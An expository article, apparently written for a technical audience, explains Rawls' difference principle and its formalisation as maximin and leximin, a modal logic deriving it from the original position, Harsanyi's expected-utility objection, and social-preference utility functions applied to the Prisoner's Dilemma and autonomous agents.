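# Rawls' maximin principle in logic and game theory for autonomous agents

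## Rawls' principle and the formal tools

The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) proposed principles for judging a society's main institutions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The best known, the difference principle, allows social and economic inequalities only where they work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". Economists soon expressed this idea mathematically by writing each person's well-being as a number and looking for the arrangement that makes the smallest number as large as possible. Logicians and computer scientists later applied the formula to how an autonomous agent (a program or robot that selects its own actions) should choose when its choice affects others, which Rawls was not writing about.

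### The difference principle

Suppose a society can have one of three economic systems. Under strict equality, everyone gets 10 units of income and wealth. Under a mixed system, unskilled workers get 14 and professionals 30, because higher pay draws people into work that raises total output. Under laissez-faire, workers get 12 and professionals 60. The difference principle favours the mixed system because it gives the workers, who are worst off, the most they could get under any feasible system. Laissez-faire fails this test even though it gives them more than equality does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* traces this to a strong idea of reciprocity, under which the better-off may gain only as long as the worst-off gain with them. Raising professionals from 30 to 60 is therefore unjust because it lowers workers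 from 14 to 12, even though it makes the society richer.

The difference principle also comes last in an order of priority. Equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, come first, and fair equality of opportunity comes second. A government therefore may not take the vote away from the poor in return for a higher minimum income. According to *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, Rawls applies this ban only under reasonably favourable conditions. In *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, Shenoy and Martin (1983) formalize the order of priority by excluding every arrangement that violates liberty or opportunity before they compare people's shares.

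Rawls wanted to distribute primary goods rather than happiness. These goods include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, and the difference principle covers the economic ones and positions of authority. Its "least advantaged" are the class of people with the lowest income prospects. Rawls assumed they participate fully in the economy, and he left the care of people with severe disabilities to other principles. He applied these ideas to what he called the basic structure of society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists its parts as the political constitution, the economic system with its laws of property and contract, and the norms that govern the family.

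Formal models of agents keep the maximin calculation from Rawls' principle and leave out most of the rest. They replace social classes with two or three players, primary goods with utilities, and a set of institutions with a single act, and they usually omit liberty and opportunity. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, rightly refer to "a utility-based version" of Rawls' principle. A utilitarian can apply one principle to both a constitution and an everyday lie. Rawls denied that any principle applies so widely and held that the right principle for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains. So a modeller who has an agent maximise the lowest payoff in each encounter needs an argument for doing so that Rawls did not supply. For the same reason, an odd result in a two-player game is weak evidence about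 whether Rawls was right about economic systems.

### Maximin and leximin

Decision theorists use "maximin" for a rule about choosing when the outcome is uncertain, which has nothing to do with fairness. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* defines the rule as choosing a prospect whose worst possible final outcome is at least as good as that of every other prospect.

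Maximising the minimum favours an option worth (4, 4) over one worth (9, 1). If the numbers are one farmer's harvests in a wet year and a dry year, the motive for this choice is caution. If they are the certain shares of two people, the motive is concern for whoever has least. A person can accept either motive and reject the other. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the maximin standard of fairness and the maximin rule for uncertainty "two very different things". According to the encyclopedia entry *Maximin Principle*, he rejected the name "maximin" for the difference principle because it invites confusion between the two, though the title of his 1974 article uses it. He had added to the confusion himself by using the maximin rule in his argument from the original position (an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing their own place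 in society). The economist Harsanyi (1975) attacked this step as irrational in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*.

Social choice theorists, who study how to rank outcomes for a whole group, also use "maximin" without "rule" to mean ranking outcomes by the lowest utility in each. That ranking produces many ties. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, compares the three-person distributions (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). The worst-off person has 2 in both, so maximin treats them as equally good. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest figures, 6 and 5, and so ranks (6, 6, 2) higher. The 49 extra units that the best-off person would have under (55, 5, 2) do not affect the ranking, because the comparison stops at the second-lowest figures.

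Let u′ and v′ be the utilities in outcomes u and v, sorted from lowest to highest. Under maximin, u is at least as good as v exactly when u′₁ ≥ v′₁. Under leximin, u is better than v exactly when there is a position k with u′ₖ > v′ₖ and u′ⱼ = v′ⱼ at every earlier position j. Rawls himself stated this refinement of maximin, which he called the "lexical difference principle", for cases where a change leaves the worst-off group unaffected.

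Leximin's refinement of maximin matters most when some people can gain without anyone losing. Maximin is indifferent between (2, 2, 2) and (2, 6, 6), while leximin ranks (2, 6, 6) higher. But leximin is discontinuous. It ranks (2, 6, 6) above (2, 3, 3), yet the ranking flips if the worst-off person in (2, 3, 3) gains a thousandth of a unit. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) cites a proof that no function can assign every list of real-valued utilities a single number so that higher numbers always mean leximin-better. Someone who wants an agent to maximise one number therefore has a practical reason to use the plain minimum or an approximation of leximin. One approximation in the same notes gives the lowest utility weight 1, the next α, the next α², and so on, with α close to zero. For Gibson's pair, (2, 6, 6) and (2, 5, 55), this yields 2 + 6α + 6α² and 2 + 5α + 55α², which agrees with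 leximin only if α is below 1/49. A game with finitely many outcomes avoids the obstacle, because a modeller can number the outcomes from worst to best.

### Comparing one person with another

To identify the worst-off person, an observer has to compare people's levels of well-being and judge, for example, that Ann is worse off than Ben. Harsanyi favoured the utilitarian standard of average utility, which ranks outcomes the same way as total utility when the number of people is fixed. Ranking by total utility requires comparing gains and losses instead, such as whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) made this difference precise by working out which changes to the utility numbers leave each ranking unchanged.

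In one example, option X gives Ann a utility of 0 and Ben 16, while option Y gives Ann 4 and Ben 9. X has the higher sum (16 against 13), and Y has the higher minimum (4 against 0). Taking the square root of every utility changes the size of gains and losses but not who is worse off than whom. X becomes (0, 4) and Y becomes (2, 3), so Y still has the higher minimum but now also has the higher sum (5 against 4). Adding 10 to Ann's original utility under both options keeps every gain and loss the same size but changes her level relative to Ben's. X becomes (10, 16) and Y becomes (14, 9), so X still has the higher sum but now also has the higher minimum, because Ben is now the worst-off person under Y.

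d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the utilitarian sum and leximin can rest on the same basic axioms and come apart only over which of these comparisons the observer may use. They warned against a tempting shortcut here. One might prefer leximin because it seems to need less information, but they thought the saving illusory: once an observer can compare people at all, levels and gains are both likely to be available.

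People have long disputed whether anyone can make interpersonal comparisons of utility. Harsanyi thought that people make them every day, for instance when they decide which friend would enjoy a present more. In his analysis, I compare my actual utility with the utility I would have in your circumstances, with your tastes, biology and life history. He granted that ignorance makes the answers unreliable. Rawls doubted such comparisons and avoided many of them by using an index of income, wealth and positions. A modeller who takes the minimum of two players' utilities cannot avoid them this way, and must assume that a payoff of 1 means the same level of well-being for both.

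Leximin is usually derived from an axiom called Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond. It applies to changes that affect only two people. If the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, without the first overtaking the second, the result must be at least as good as before, however small the gain and however large the loss. Bosmans and Ooghe restate Hammond's 1976 theorem that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity (it does not matter who holds which utility) and strong Pareto (an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses).

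The words "however large the loss" distinguish Hammond equity from the older Pigou–Dalton principle, which, as *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) sets it out, approves transfers from better-off to worse-off people only if the total stays the same. Bosmans and Ooghe give a case in which one person rises from 10 to 11, another falls from 100 to 11, and two more stay at 1,000. Hammond equity supports the change, but an egalitarian could reasonably object, since inequality increases according to the Gini index and several other standard measures. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that a society that follows leximin whenever only two people have a stake must always follow it, provided that any combination of individual welfare functions is possible and the choice between two options depends on those options alone.

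### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory describes situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. A normal-form game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player receives at every strategy profile, which is a list of one strategy per player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the story behind the name, they are arrested suspects who can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other.

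The payoffs have traditional letters. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation T = 3, and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S = 0. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R = 2, and if both defect, each gets the punishment P = 1.

| Row | Column | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
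| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest utility, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is strictly better for Row in both cases, so it is Row's best response to either choice and strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, that is, the only profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

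An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player ends up with nothing, so Pareto optimality alone is a poor guide to fairness. Shenoy and Martin proved that in a society of two groups the difference principle amounts to choosing the most equal of the Pareto-optimal arrangements. In this game, that rule selects mutual cooperation, as does maximizing the minimum payoff.

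Mutual cooperation has both the highest minimum payoff and the highest sum, but the two standards rank the other outcomes differently. Mutual defection has a higher minimum than one-sided defection (1 against 0) but a lower sum (2 against 3). This matters when Column will defect whatever Row does. Row should then cooperate to maximize the sum, taking 0 while Column gets 3, but defect to maximize the minimum, which gives both players 1. Leximin changes nothing in this game, since the only tied outcomes are the two with one defector, and they contain the same payoffs in a different order.

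The game also shows that following the maximin rule differs from caring about the worst-off. A selfish and very cautious Row defects, because Row's worst payoff is 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. A Row who wants to maximize the lower of the two players' payoffs, and who expects Column to cooperate, cooperates.

### Modal logic

Some of the models use logic instead of payoff tables. A modal logic extends ordinary logic to describe what must or might be the case. It starts from a set of states, often called possible worlds, and a relation that links some states to others. The formula □p is true at a state if p is true at every state related to it, and ◇p is true if p is true at one or more of them. What □ means depends on the relation. If the relation links states that an agent cannot tell apart, □p means that the agent knows p. If it links each state to those at least as good for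 the agent, □p means that p holds in all of those states. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four outcomes can serve as states. If two outcomes are related whenever Row plays the same strategy in both, □p means that Row's strategy guarantees p, whatever Column does. For example, if p is "Row gets at least 1", then □p is true at mutual defection, because Row gets 1 or 3 in the related states, but false at mutual cooperation, because Column might have defected and left Row with 0.

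## A logic that derives the difference principle from the original position

Rawls claimed that people in the original position would choose the difference principle. Thijs De Coninck and Frederik Van De Putte proved a version of this claim in *The Original Position: A Logical Analysis* (2020), a paper for a conference on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). They showed that a choice satisfies the difference principle exactly when any rational individual could make it in the original position. Their proof is short, and most of the dispute about it concerns the word "rational".

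### The original position

In Rawls' thought experiment, people behind a "veil of ignorance" agree on principles for the society they will live in. The veil hides their class, race, gender, talents, religion and idea of a good life. They still know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, and each wants to do as well as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls designed the veil to fix a fault in John Locke's social contract. Locke's contractors know who they are, so men with property can bargain for a constitution under which only they vote. Nobody behind the veil can bargain like this, because nobody knows which rules would favour them.

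The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one, since only actual agreements create obligations. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls used the agreement to find out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to, not to create obligations. People who already think that race and class are bad reasons for favouring a principle can ask which principle they would pick without knowing their own race or class.

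The veil also makes the problem much easier to formalize. If everyone has the same information and reasons in the same way, there is nothing to negotiate, and one person's choice can represent everyone's. Rawls wrote that this "connects the theory of justice with the theory of rational choice".

### Guaranteed utility and two kinds of admissible choice

A model in this logic has a set of individuals, a set of states and a utility for each individual at each state. A choice is the set of states that could result from making it. The decision-maker picks the set, but not which state in it becomes actual. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Row's choice to cooperate is the set of the two outcomes in which Row cooperates.

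De Coninck and Van De Putte use an example with two individuals, here called Ann and Ben, and two choices, X and Y. X leads to utilities of either (3, 1) or (2, 4), with Ann's listed first, and Y leads to either (2, 2) or (1, 4).

The guaranteed utility of a choice for an individual is the lowest utility the individual could get from it. X guarantees Ann 2, because she gets 3 or 2, but it guarantees Ben only 1. A choice is admissible for an individual if no other available choice has a higher guaranteed utility for that individual, which is the maximin rule applied to one person's own payoffs.

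A choice's minimum is the lowest value that any individual receives in any of its states. A choice is admissible under the difference principle if no other choice has a higher minimum.

| Choice | Guaranteed to Ann | Guaranteed to Ben | Lowest utility for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: (3, 1) or (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y: (2, 2) or (1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ann's only admissible choice is X, and Ben's is Y. The difference principle allows both, because somebody could end up with 1 either way. So neither Ann's nor Ben's self-interest matches the principle as long as they know who they are.

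### Positions and the update

To represent the veil, the model must separate people from the positions they hold. De Coninck and Van De Putte add a set of positions and, at each state, an assignment of individuals to positions. A person's utility at a state is the utility of the position they hold there. Suppose Ann is a farmer and Ben is a miller. The outcome (3, 1) now means the farmer gets 3 and the miller gets 1.

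Moving to the original position updates the model by replacing each state with one copy for every possible assignment of people to positions. Each copy belongs to the same choice as the state it replaces. With two people and two positions, every state becomes two, one in which Ann farms and Ben mills and one in which Ben farms and Ann mills.

After the update, X could give Ann 3 or 2 as the farmer and 1 or 4 as the miller, so her guaranteed utility from X drops from 2 to 1. Y could give her 2 or 1 as the farmer and 2 or 4 as the miller, so it still guarantees her 1. Ben has the same four possible utilities for each choice. Both choices are therefore admissible for both people, as they are under the difference principle.

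The key lemma generalizes this to any individual and any choice. The utility that the choice guarantees the individual after the update equals the lowest utility that it could give anyone before the update.

1. Take any individual i and any choice X. After the update, i could hold any position at any state in X. The utilities that i might get are therefore those of all the positions, at all the states in X.
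2. Before the update, somebody held each position. The utilities of all the positions are therefore the same numbers as the utilities of all the people.
3. The lowest number that i might get after the update is therefore the lowest number that anyone might get before it, which proves the lemma.
4. X is admissible for i after the update if no other choice guarantees i more. By the lemma, this holds exactly when no other choice has a higher minimum for society, which is the condition for satisfying the difference principle.

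The proof does not depend on who i is, so the theorem can refer to one rational individual or to all of them. Adding a third choice Z, with outcomes (2, 2) and (2, 3), gives an example without a tie. Only Z guarantees everyone at least 2, so the difference principle selects Z alone. Behind the veil, Ann and Ben would also both choose only Z.

### The theorem inside the logic

Besides reasoning about the models, De Coninck and Van De Putte wanted to state and derive the result in a formal language. This requires an operator for "in the original position", written [OP]. The formula [OP]φ is true in a model exactly when φ is true in the model produced by the update. Logicians had already used similar operators for public announcements, which change what people know.

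As before, □φ means that the present choice guarantees φ. Let Eφ mean that φ is true of some available choice. Let uᵢ ≥ n mean that individual i has a utility of at least n. The two kinds of admissibility then become:

- Aᵢ (the choice is admissible for i): for every value n, if E□(uᵢ ≥ n), then □(uᵢ ≥ n).
- D (the choice satisfies the difference principle): for every value n, if E□(everyone has at least n), then □(everyone has at least n).

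A choice is admissible for Ann if it guarantees her every level that some available choice would guarantee her. The theorem becomes D ↔ [OP]Aᵢ for each individual i.

Reduction axioms make it possible to derive this formula. They are equivalences that let a reader rewrite any sentence containing [OP] as one without it. The operator has no effect on facts that do not depend on who holds which position, and it passes through "not" and "and". The equivalence that matters most here concerns guarantees:

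[OP]□(uᵢ ≥ n) ↔ □(everyone has at least n)

For example, "in the original position, X guarantees Ann at least 2" becomes "X guarantees everyone at least 2". This is false, since Ben could get 1. Rewriting every guarantee in Aᵢ this way turns [OP]Aᵢ into D, which completes the derivation.

The axioms can remove [OP] from any sentence, so the operator adds convenience but no expressive power. In the logic, a claim about the hypothetical choice is therefore a claim about how real people fare under each option, and its force comes from whatever reasons there are to care about the minimum. This fits the encyclopedia's answer to Dworkin rather well.

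### Obligations from fairness

Deontic logicians often define an obligation as something that holds under every acceptable choice, so the two kinds of admissibility give two kinds of obligation. Something is obligatory for Ann's self-interest if every choice admissible for her guarantees it, and obligatory on grounds of fairness if every choice that satisfies the difference principle guarantees it.

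If only X and Y are available, Ann's self-interest requires X. X always gives somebody a utility of at least 3, so her self-interest also requires that somebody gets at least 3. Fairness does not require that, because it permits Y, which could lead to (2, 2). Fairness requires only that everyone gets at least 1, which both choices guarantee. If Z becomes available, fairness requires Z, and therefore that everyone gets at least 2.

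According to the theorem, something is obligatory on grounds of fairness exactly when it would be obligatory for any individual's self-interest in the original position. This equivalence holds for facts that do not depend on who occupies which position, but it can fail for other facts. For example, suppose Ann is the farmer and the only available choice makes the farmer rich. That choice guarantees that Ann is rich, but it would not guarantee this behind the veil, where she might not be the farmer. An agent can follow these fairness obligations without any concern for others in its utility function, provided that it reasons selfishly as if it might be anyone.

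### What the proof needs

Step 2 fails if a position can be vacant. Suppose there are two people and three positions, the third of which is vacant. One choice gives the positions payoffs of 3, 3 and 0, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1. The two people get 3 each under the first choice and 2 each under the second, so the difference principle selects the first. But a chooser behind the veil who thinks they might land in the third position would compare 0 with 1 and select the second. A law that permits slavery in a country with no slaves is an example, and one could argue that the chooser is right to worry about it. The theorem excludes such cases.

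The proof also assumes finitely many utility values. If a choice could lead to utilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on without end, none of its outcomes would be the worst, and the definitions of Aᵢ and D would need infinitely many clauses.

De Coninck and Van De Putte left lexicographic preferences open in 2020, and the tie between X and Y shows why they matter. The four utilities, from lowest to highest, are 1, 2, 3, 4 for X and 1, 2, 2, 4 for Y, so leximin breaks the tie in favour of X. Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs have claimed that the original position supports this lexical version of the difference principle and not the plain one. De Coninck and Van De Putte addressed that claim in *Original position arguments and social choice under ignorance* (2022) and distinguished three ways to specify the principle when the outcome of a policy is also unknown.

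The strongest assumption is that a rational individual follows the maximin rule. The logic's definition of an admissible choice includes this assumption without argument.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975) thought that following the maximin rule would be absurd in ordinary life. In his example, someone in New York can keep a tedious, badly paid job there or take an excellent one in Chicago, but getting to Chicago means flying, and the plane might crash. If the person looks only at the worst possible outcome, they must turn the Chicago job down, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi argued that a person who follows the rule in the original position acts as if they were almost certain to end up worst off, and that they have no grounds for doing so.

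Harsanyi proposed that the parties should instead treat every position as equally likely and maximize expected utility, which leads to the principle of average utility. The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945, and *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Rawls did not originate the idea that rational people would agree on a principle in such a position. If both states and positions are equally likely, X is worth (3 + 1 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 to anyone behind the veil, and Y is worth (2 + 2 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.25. Harsanyi's rule therefore selects only X, whereas the maximin rule allows both.

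This disagreement is a problem for the maximin rule. X's sorted utilities are at least as high as Y's at every rank and higher at one, so anyone who treats the four possibilities as equally likely should prefer X, however cautious they are. Leximin avoids this problem and still gives priority to the worst-off.

Z is a better test of the deeper dispute. Its average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.25, so Harsanyi's rule still selects X, while both maximin and leximin select Z. Many people would probably find Z attractive because it removes the risk of getting 1, but they may be reading the numbers as amounts of money. If the numbers were incomes, and the benefit of income grew with its logarithm, X and Z would have the same average utility, because 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 both equal 24. A slightly more cautious person would then choose Z by Harsanyi's own method. Harsanyi argued that utilities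 already include this caution, so a rule that adds more of it counts it twice.

Rawls did not recommend the maximin rule for every decision. In *A Theory of Justice*, he named three conditions that make it reasonable:

- The chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the maximin rule would secure.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

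The flight to Chicago fails the first condition, since people know roughly how rare crashes are, and it probably fails the second. Rawls thought the original position meets all three, because the parties know no probabilities and could end up without basic liberties under a utilitarian constitution. This is a good argument for protecting liberties but a weaker one for the difference principle. In the earlier example of three economic systems, it is hard to see why an income of 12 for unskilled workers would be unacceptable if 14 is fine.

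De Coninck and Van De Putte's models do not represent the second and third conditions. The rule treats a utility of 1 the same way whether it means slavery or a slightly smaller flat. The theorem therefore applies the maximin rule more widely than Rawls did. Rawls also said in 1974 that his reasons for the maximin standard of fairness were "completely independent" of the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, so rejecting the theorem's assumption does not answer his whole case.

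### Replies to Harsanyi

One problem with Harsanyi's equal probabilities is that they depend on how the possibilities are divided. De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, give an example with two options. The first gives everyone 3 in one state and 1 in another, and the second gives everyone 2 in both, so their averages are equal. Splitting the bad state in two, as one might split "rain" into "light rain" and "heavy rain", changes no payoffs but lowers the first option's average to 5/3, so the second option wins. Maximin favors the second option both before and after the split.

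The same difficulty affects positions. If ninety people are farmers and ten are millers, an equal chance of being each person differs from an equal chance of holding each position. The parties would need to know how many people hold each position to apply an equal chance of being each person, but to find the minimum they need to know only that someone holds each position.

*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* raises a related objection to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who proposed that the parties use equal probabilities but give extra weight to worse outcomes. One version of her formula starts with the lowest utility and adds each further gain, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. For X, this gives 1 + (3/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 1.875. For Z, it gives 2 + (1/4)² ≈ 2.06, so Z ranks higher. Replacing the squares with the plain probabilities would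 give Harsanyi's averages, and replacing them with zero would give the minimum. According to the paper, the ideals of impartiality behind Rawls' question rule out the information the parties would need to assign equal chances. If so, the objection also counts against Harsanyi's answer to that question.

But rejecting equal probabilities does not establish the maximin rule. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard criteria for choosing without probabilities, including Harsanyi's and Rawls'. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. These are 4 and 1 for X and 3 and 2 for Z, so a chooser who gives the best outcome more than half the weight selects X. The last criterion, minimax regret, compares what each option would have given in the same state. De Coninck and Van De Putte's 2020 models cannot express this comparison because each choice has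 its own states.

Michael Moehler thinks that the argument about decision theory misses the main issue. In *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* (2018), he argues that Rawls and Harsanyi reach different conclusions about justice because they set out to model different moral ideals, and that neither wins the dispute. A formal result in *A Story of Consistency* (2023) fits this reading. The paper characterizes Rawls' solution by five axioms, only one of which separates it from Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian solution. That axiom covers cases in which either of two sets of utilities might be the true one and nobody knows the probabilities. It assigns each person the lower of their two utilities under each option, much as guaranteed utility does in the logic. The two solutions share their other assumptions about fairness, such as treating people anonymously.

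Moehler seems right that the theorem can show that impartiality plus the maximin rule leads to the difference principle, but not that a moral person should combine impartiality with that much caution. A designer who builds the rule into a machine has to defend that choice separately.

### Which rules the original position can support

De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) prove that the same transformation turns the maximin rule into Rawls' difference principle and the expected utility rule into Harsanyi's average expected utility. They then ask which other rules for society would follow from different individual rules. They require an individual's rule to depend only on that individual's own payoffs, to ignore the labels of states and options, and to give the same result if every state is copied the same number of times.

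They prove that a rule for society has such a derivation exactly when it satisfies two conditions. First, swapping people's payoffs within a state, in the same way for every option, must not change which options the rule selects. Second, moving one person's payoffs between states, again in the same way for every option, must not change the selection.

These conditions exclude some plausible versions of Rawls' idea, including one that maximizes the lowest individual expected utility. Suppose X and Y give Ann and Ben payoffs that depend on the same two equally likely states. X gives (3, 1) in the first state and (2, 4) in the second, while Y gives (2, 2) and (1, 4). Ann and Ben can both expect 2.5 from X, but Ann can expect only 1.5 from Y, so this version selects X. If Ann's and Ben's payoffs in the second state are swapped, X gives (3, 1) and (4, 2), and Y gives (2, 2) and (4, 1). The lowest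 expectation is then Ben's 1.5 under both options, so X and Y tie. The swap changes nothing for someone behind the veil, so no original position argument can support this version.

Another version takes the lowest utility in each state and then averages these values. With the original numbers, X and Y both get 1.5. Swapping Ann's payoffs between the two states gives (2, 1) and (3, 4) for X, and (1, 2) and (2, 4) for Y. The averages are then 2 for X and 1.5 for Y, so X ranks above Y instead of tying with it, and this version fails the second condition.

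One might respond that these versions are simply wrong. De Coninck and Van De Putte give an example that makes this response uncomfortable, which they base partly on the economist Peter Diamond's work from 1967. Three policies have the following utilities for Ann and Ben:

| Policy | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| b | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| c | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

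Under policy a, Ann always loses and Ben always wins. Policy b gives each of them a chance, and policy c ensures that they end up equal. Most people would see a difference in fairness between these policies, and many would rank a last. But someone behind the veil sees only two ways of getting 0 and two ways of getting 1 under each policy. The difference principle and average expected utility both rank the three as equally good, and every other rule that an original position argument can support must do the same.

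The paper describes three possible responses. One is to keep the original position as the test of fairness and accept that it cannot distinguish between these policies. Another is to conclude that the original position is a poor test. The third, which the paper presents as the most promising, is to change the model of ignorance.

De Coninck and Van De Putte prove that if an individual's rule may depend on the labels of states without restriction, every rule for society can be derived from some individual rule, so every rule for society passes the test. Labels would let the chooser notice which states differ only in who holds which position, but their use has to be restricted.

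De Coninck and Van De Putte suggest instead treating ignorance of what the economy will do and ignorance of who one will be as separate dimensions. The chooser could then see that policy a leaves one person at 0 whatever the economy does, without knowing whether they are that person. Relabelling the people or the states of the economy would make no difference, but payoffs could no longer move freely between the two dimensions. De Coninck and Van De Putte expect that such a model could support both of the versions that their conditions exclude, without supporting every rule, but they leave its formal details to future work.

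## Utility functions that give weight to the worst-off

The people in De Coninck and Van De Putte's logic care only about themselves, and they choose fairly because they do not know which position they will hold. Economists usually model fairness in people who do know their position, by giving them social preferences, which depend on what others receive as well as on their own payoff. Rawls' concern for the worst-off becomes one term in a utility function, and experiments can show how much weight people give it.

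### Charness and Rabin's function

The economists Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed this utility for person i, where π₁ to πₙ are everyone's payoffs in money:

Vᵢ = (1 − λ)·πᵢ + λ·[δ·min(π₁, …, πₙ) + (1 − δ)·(π₁ + … + πₙ)]

The expression in square brackets is the social part. The parameter λ, which runs from 0 to 1, sets its weight relative to the person's own payoff. The person is selfish at λ = 0, and at λ = 1 they care about their own payoff no more than about anyone else's.

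The parameter δ also runs from 0 to 1 and divides the social part between the lowest payoff and the total. Charness and Rabin call δ = 1 the "maximin" or "Rawlsian" case. At δ = 0, only the total matters. They acknowledge that considering the whole distribution and giving more weight to lower payoffs would be more realistic, but they use the minimum for simplicity.

With two people and δ = 1, a person who has more than the other gives the other's payoff a weight of λ and their own a weight of 1 − λ. A person who has less gives the other's payoff no weight, because raising it would not raise the minimum.

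### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

If Row has these preferences with δ = 1, Row's utility is (1 − λ) times Row's payoff plus λ times the lower of the two payoffs.

| Row | Column | Row's payoff | Minimum | Row's utility | Utility if λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3(1 − λ) | 1.5 |
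| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 from cooperating and 3(1 − λ) from defecting. Cooperating is therefore a best response when 2 ≥ 3(1 − λ), which means λ ≥ 1/3. If Column defects, Row gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so defecting is the best response for every λ.

When both players have a λ above 1/3, they are in an assurance game, where cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, so each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability p, Row's expected utility is 2p from cooperating and 3(1 − λ)p + (1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when p ≥ 1/(3λ). A Row with λ = 1/2 therefore needs p to be at least 2/3, and even a Row with λ = 1 needs it to be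 at least 1/3.

Caring about the total has a different effect. With δ = 0, Row needs a λ of at least 1/2 to cooperate with a cooperator, but at that level Row is also willing to cooperate with a defector, since Row's loss of 1 gives Column an extra 2. For other values of δ, cooperating with a cooperator requires λ ≥ 1/(2 + δ), and cooperating with a defector requires λ(1 − δ) ≥ 1/2, which is impossible once δ exceeds 1/2. An agent built to care mainly about the minimum therefore cooperates more readily with cooperators, and defectors cannot exploit it once it expects them to defect. However, two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection.

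In *When the Group Matters*, Lorini and Moisan (2013) note that Charness and Rabin's function can predict cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but does not settle a simpler problem called Hi-Lo. In their version, Alice and Bob each buy a tin of paint for the same room. Each gets 10 if both buy blue, 5 if both buy green, and nothing if the colours differ. Blue is better for both, but green is still a best response to green. Because Alice and Bob always get the same payoff as each other, this is true for every λ and δ, so changing the players' preferences does not by itself get them to the better equilibrium.

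### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. For two people with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, their function is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The α term penalizes an agent for being behind, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. Economists often call these penalties envy and guilt. This guilt depends only on the final gap between the two payoffs, whereas guilt-dependent utility also depends on what the agent could have done instead. Computer scientists have since used both penalties to train agents.

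The lower of two payoffs equals one's own payoff minus any amount by which one is ahead, so with δ = 1, Charness and Rabin's Rawlsian function simplifies to xᵢ − λ·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0). This is Fehr and Schmidt's function with β = λ and no envy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion gives the same threshold, since cooperating with a cooperator is a best response when β ≥ 1/3. Envy only makes defecting against a defector more attractive, so observing who cooperates in this game cannot show which of the two functions is right.

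The functions differ in how they treat a player who has less than the other. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, player B chose between an outcome that gave A 800 and B 200 and one that gave both nothing. Maximin selects the first outcome because its minimum payoff is 200 rather than 0. Fehr and Schmidt's function gives B a utility of 200 − 600α for that outcome, where α is the weight B puts on being behind, so anyone with an α above 1/3 should prefer that both get nothing. None of the 36 people who faced this choice chose nothing for both.

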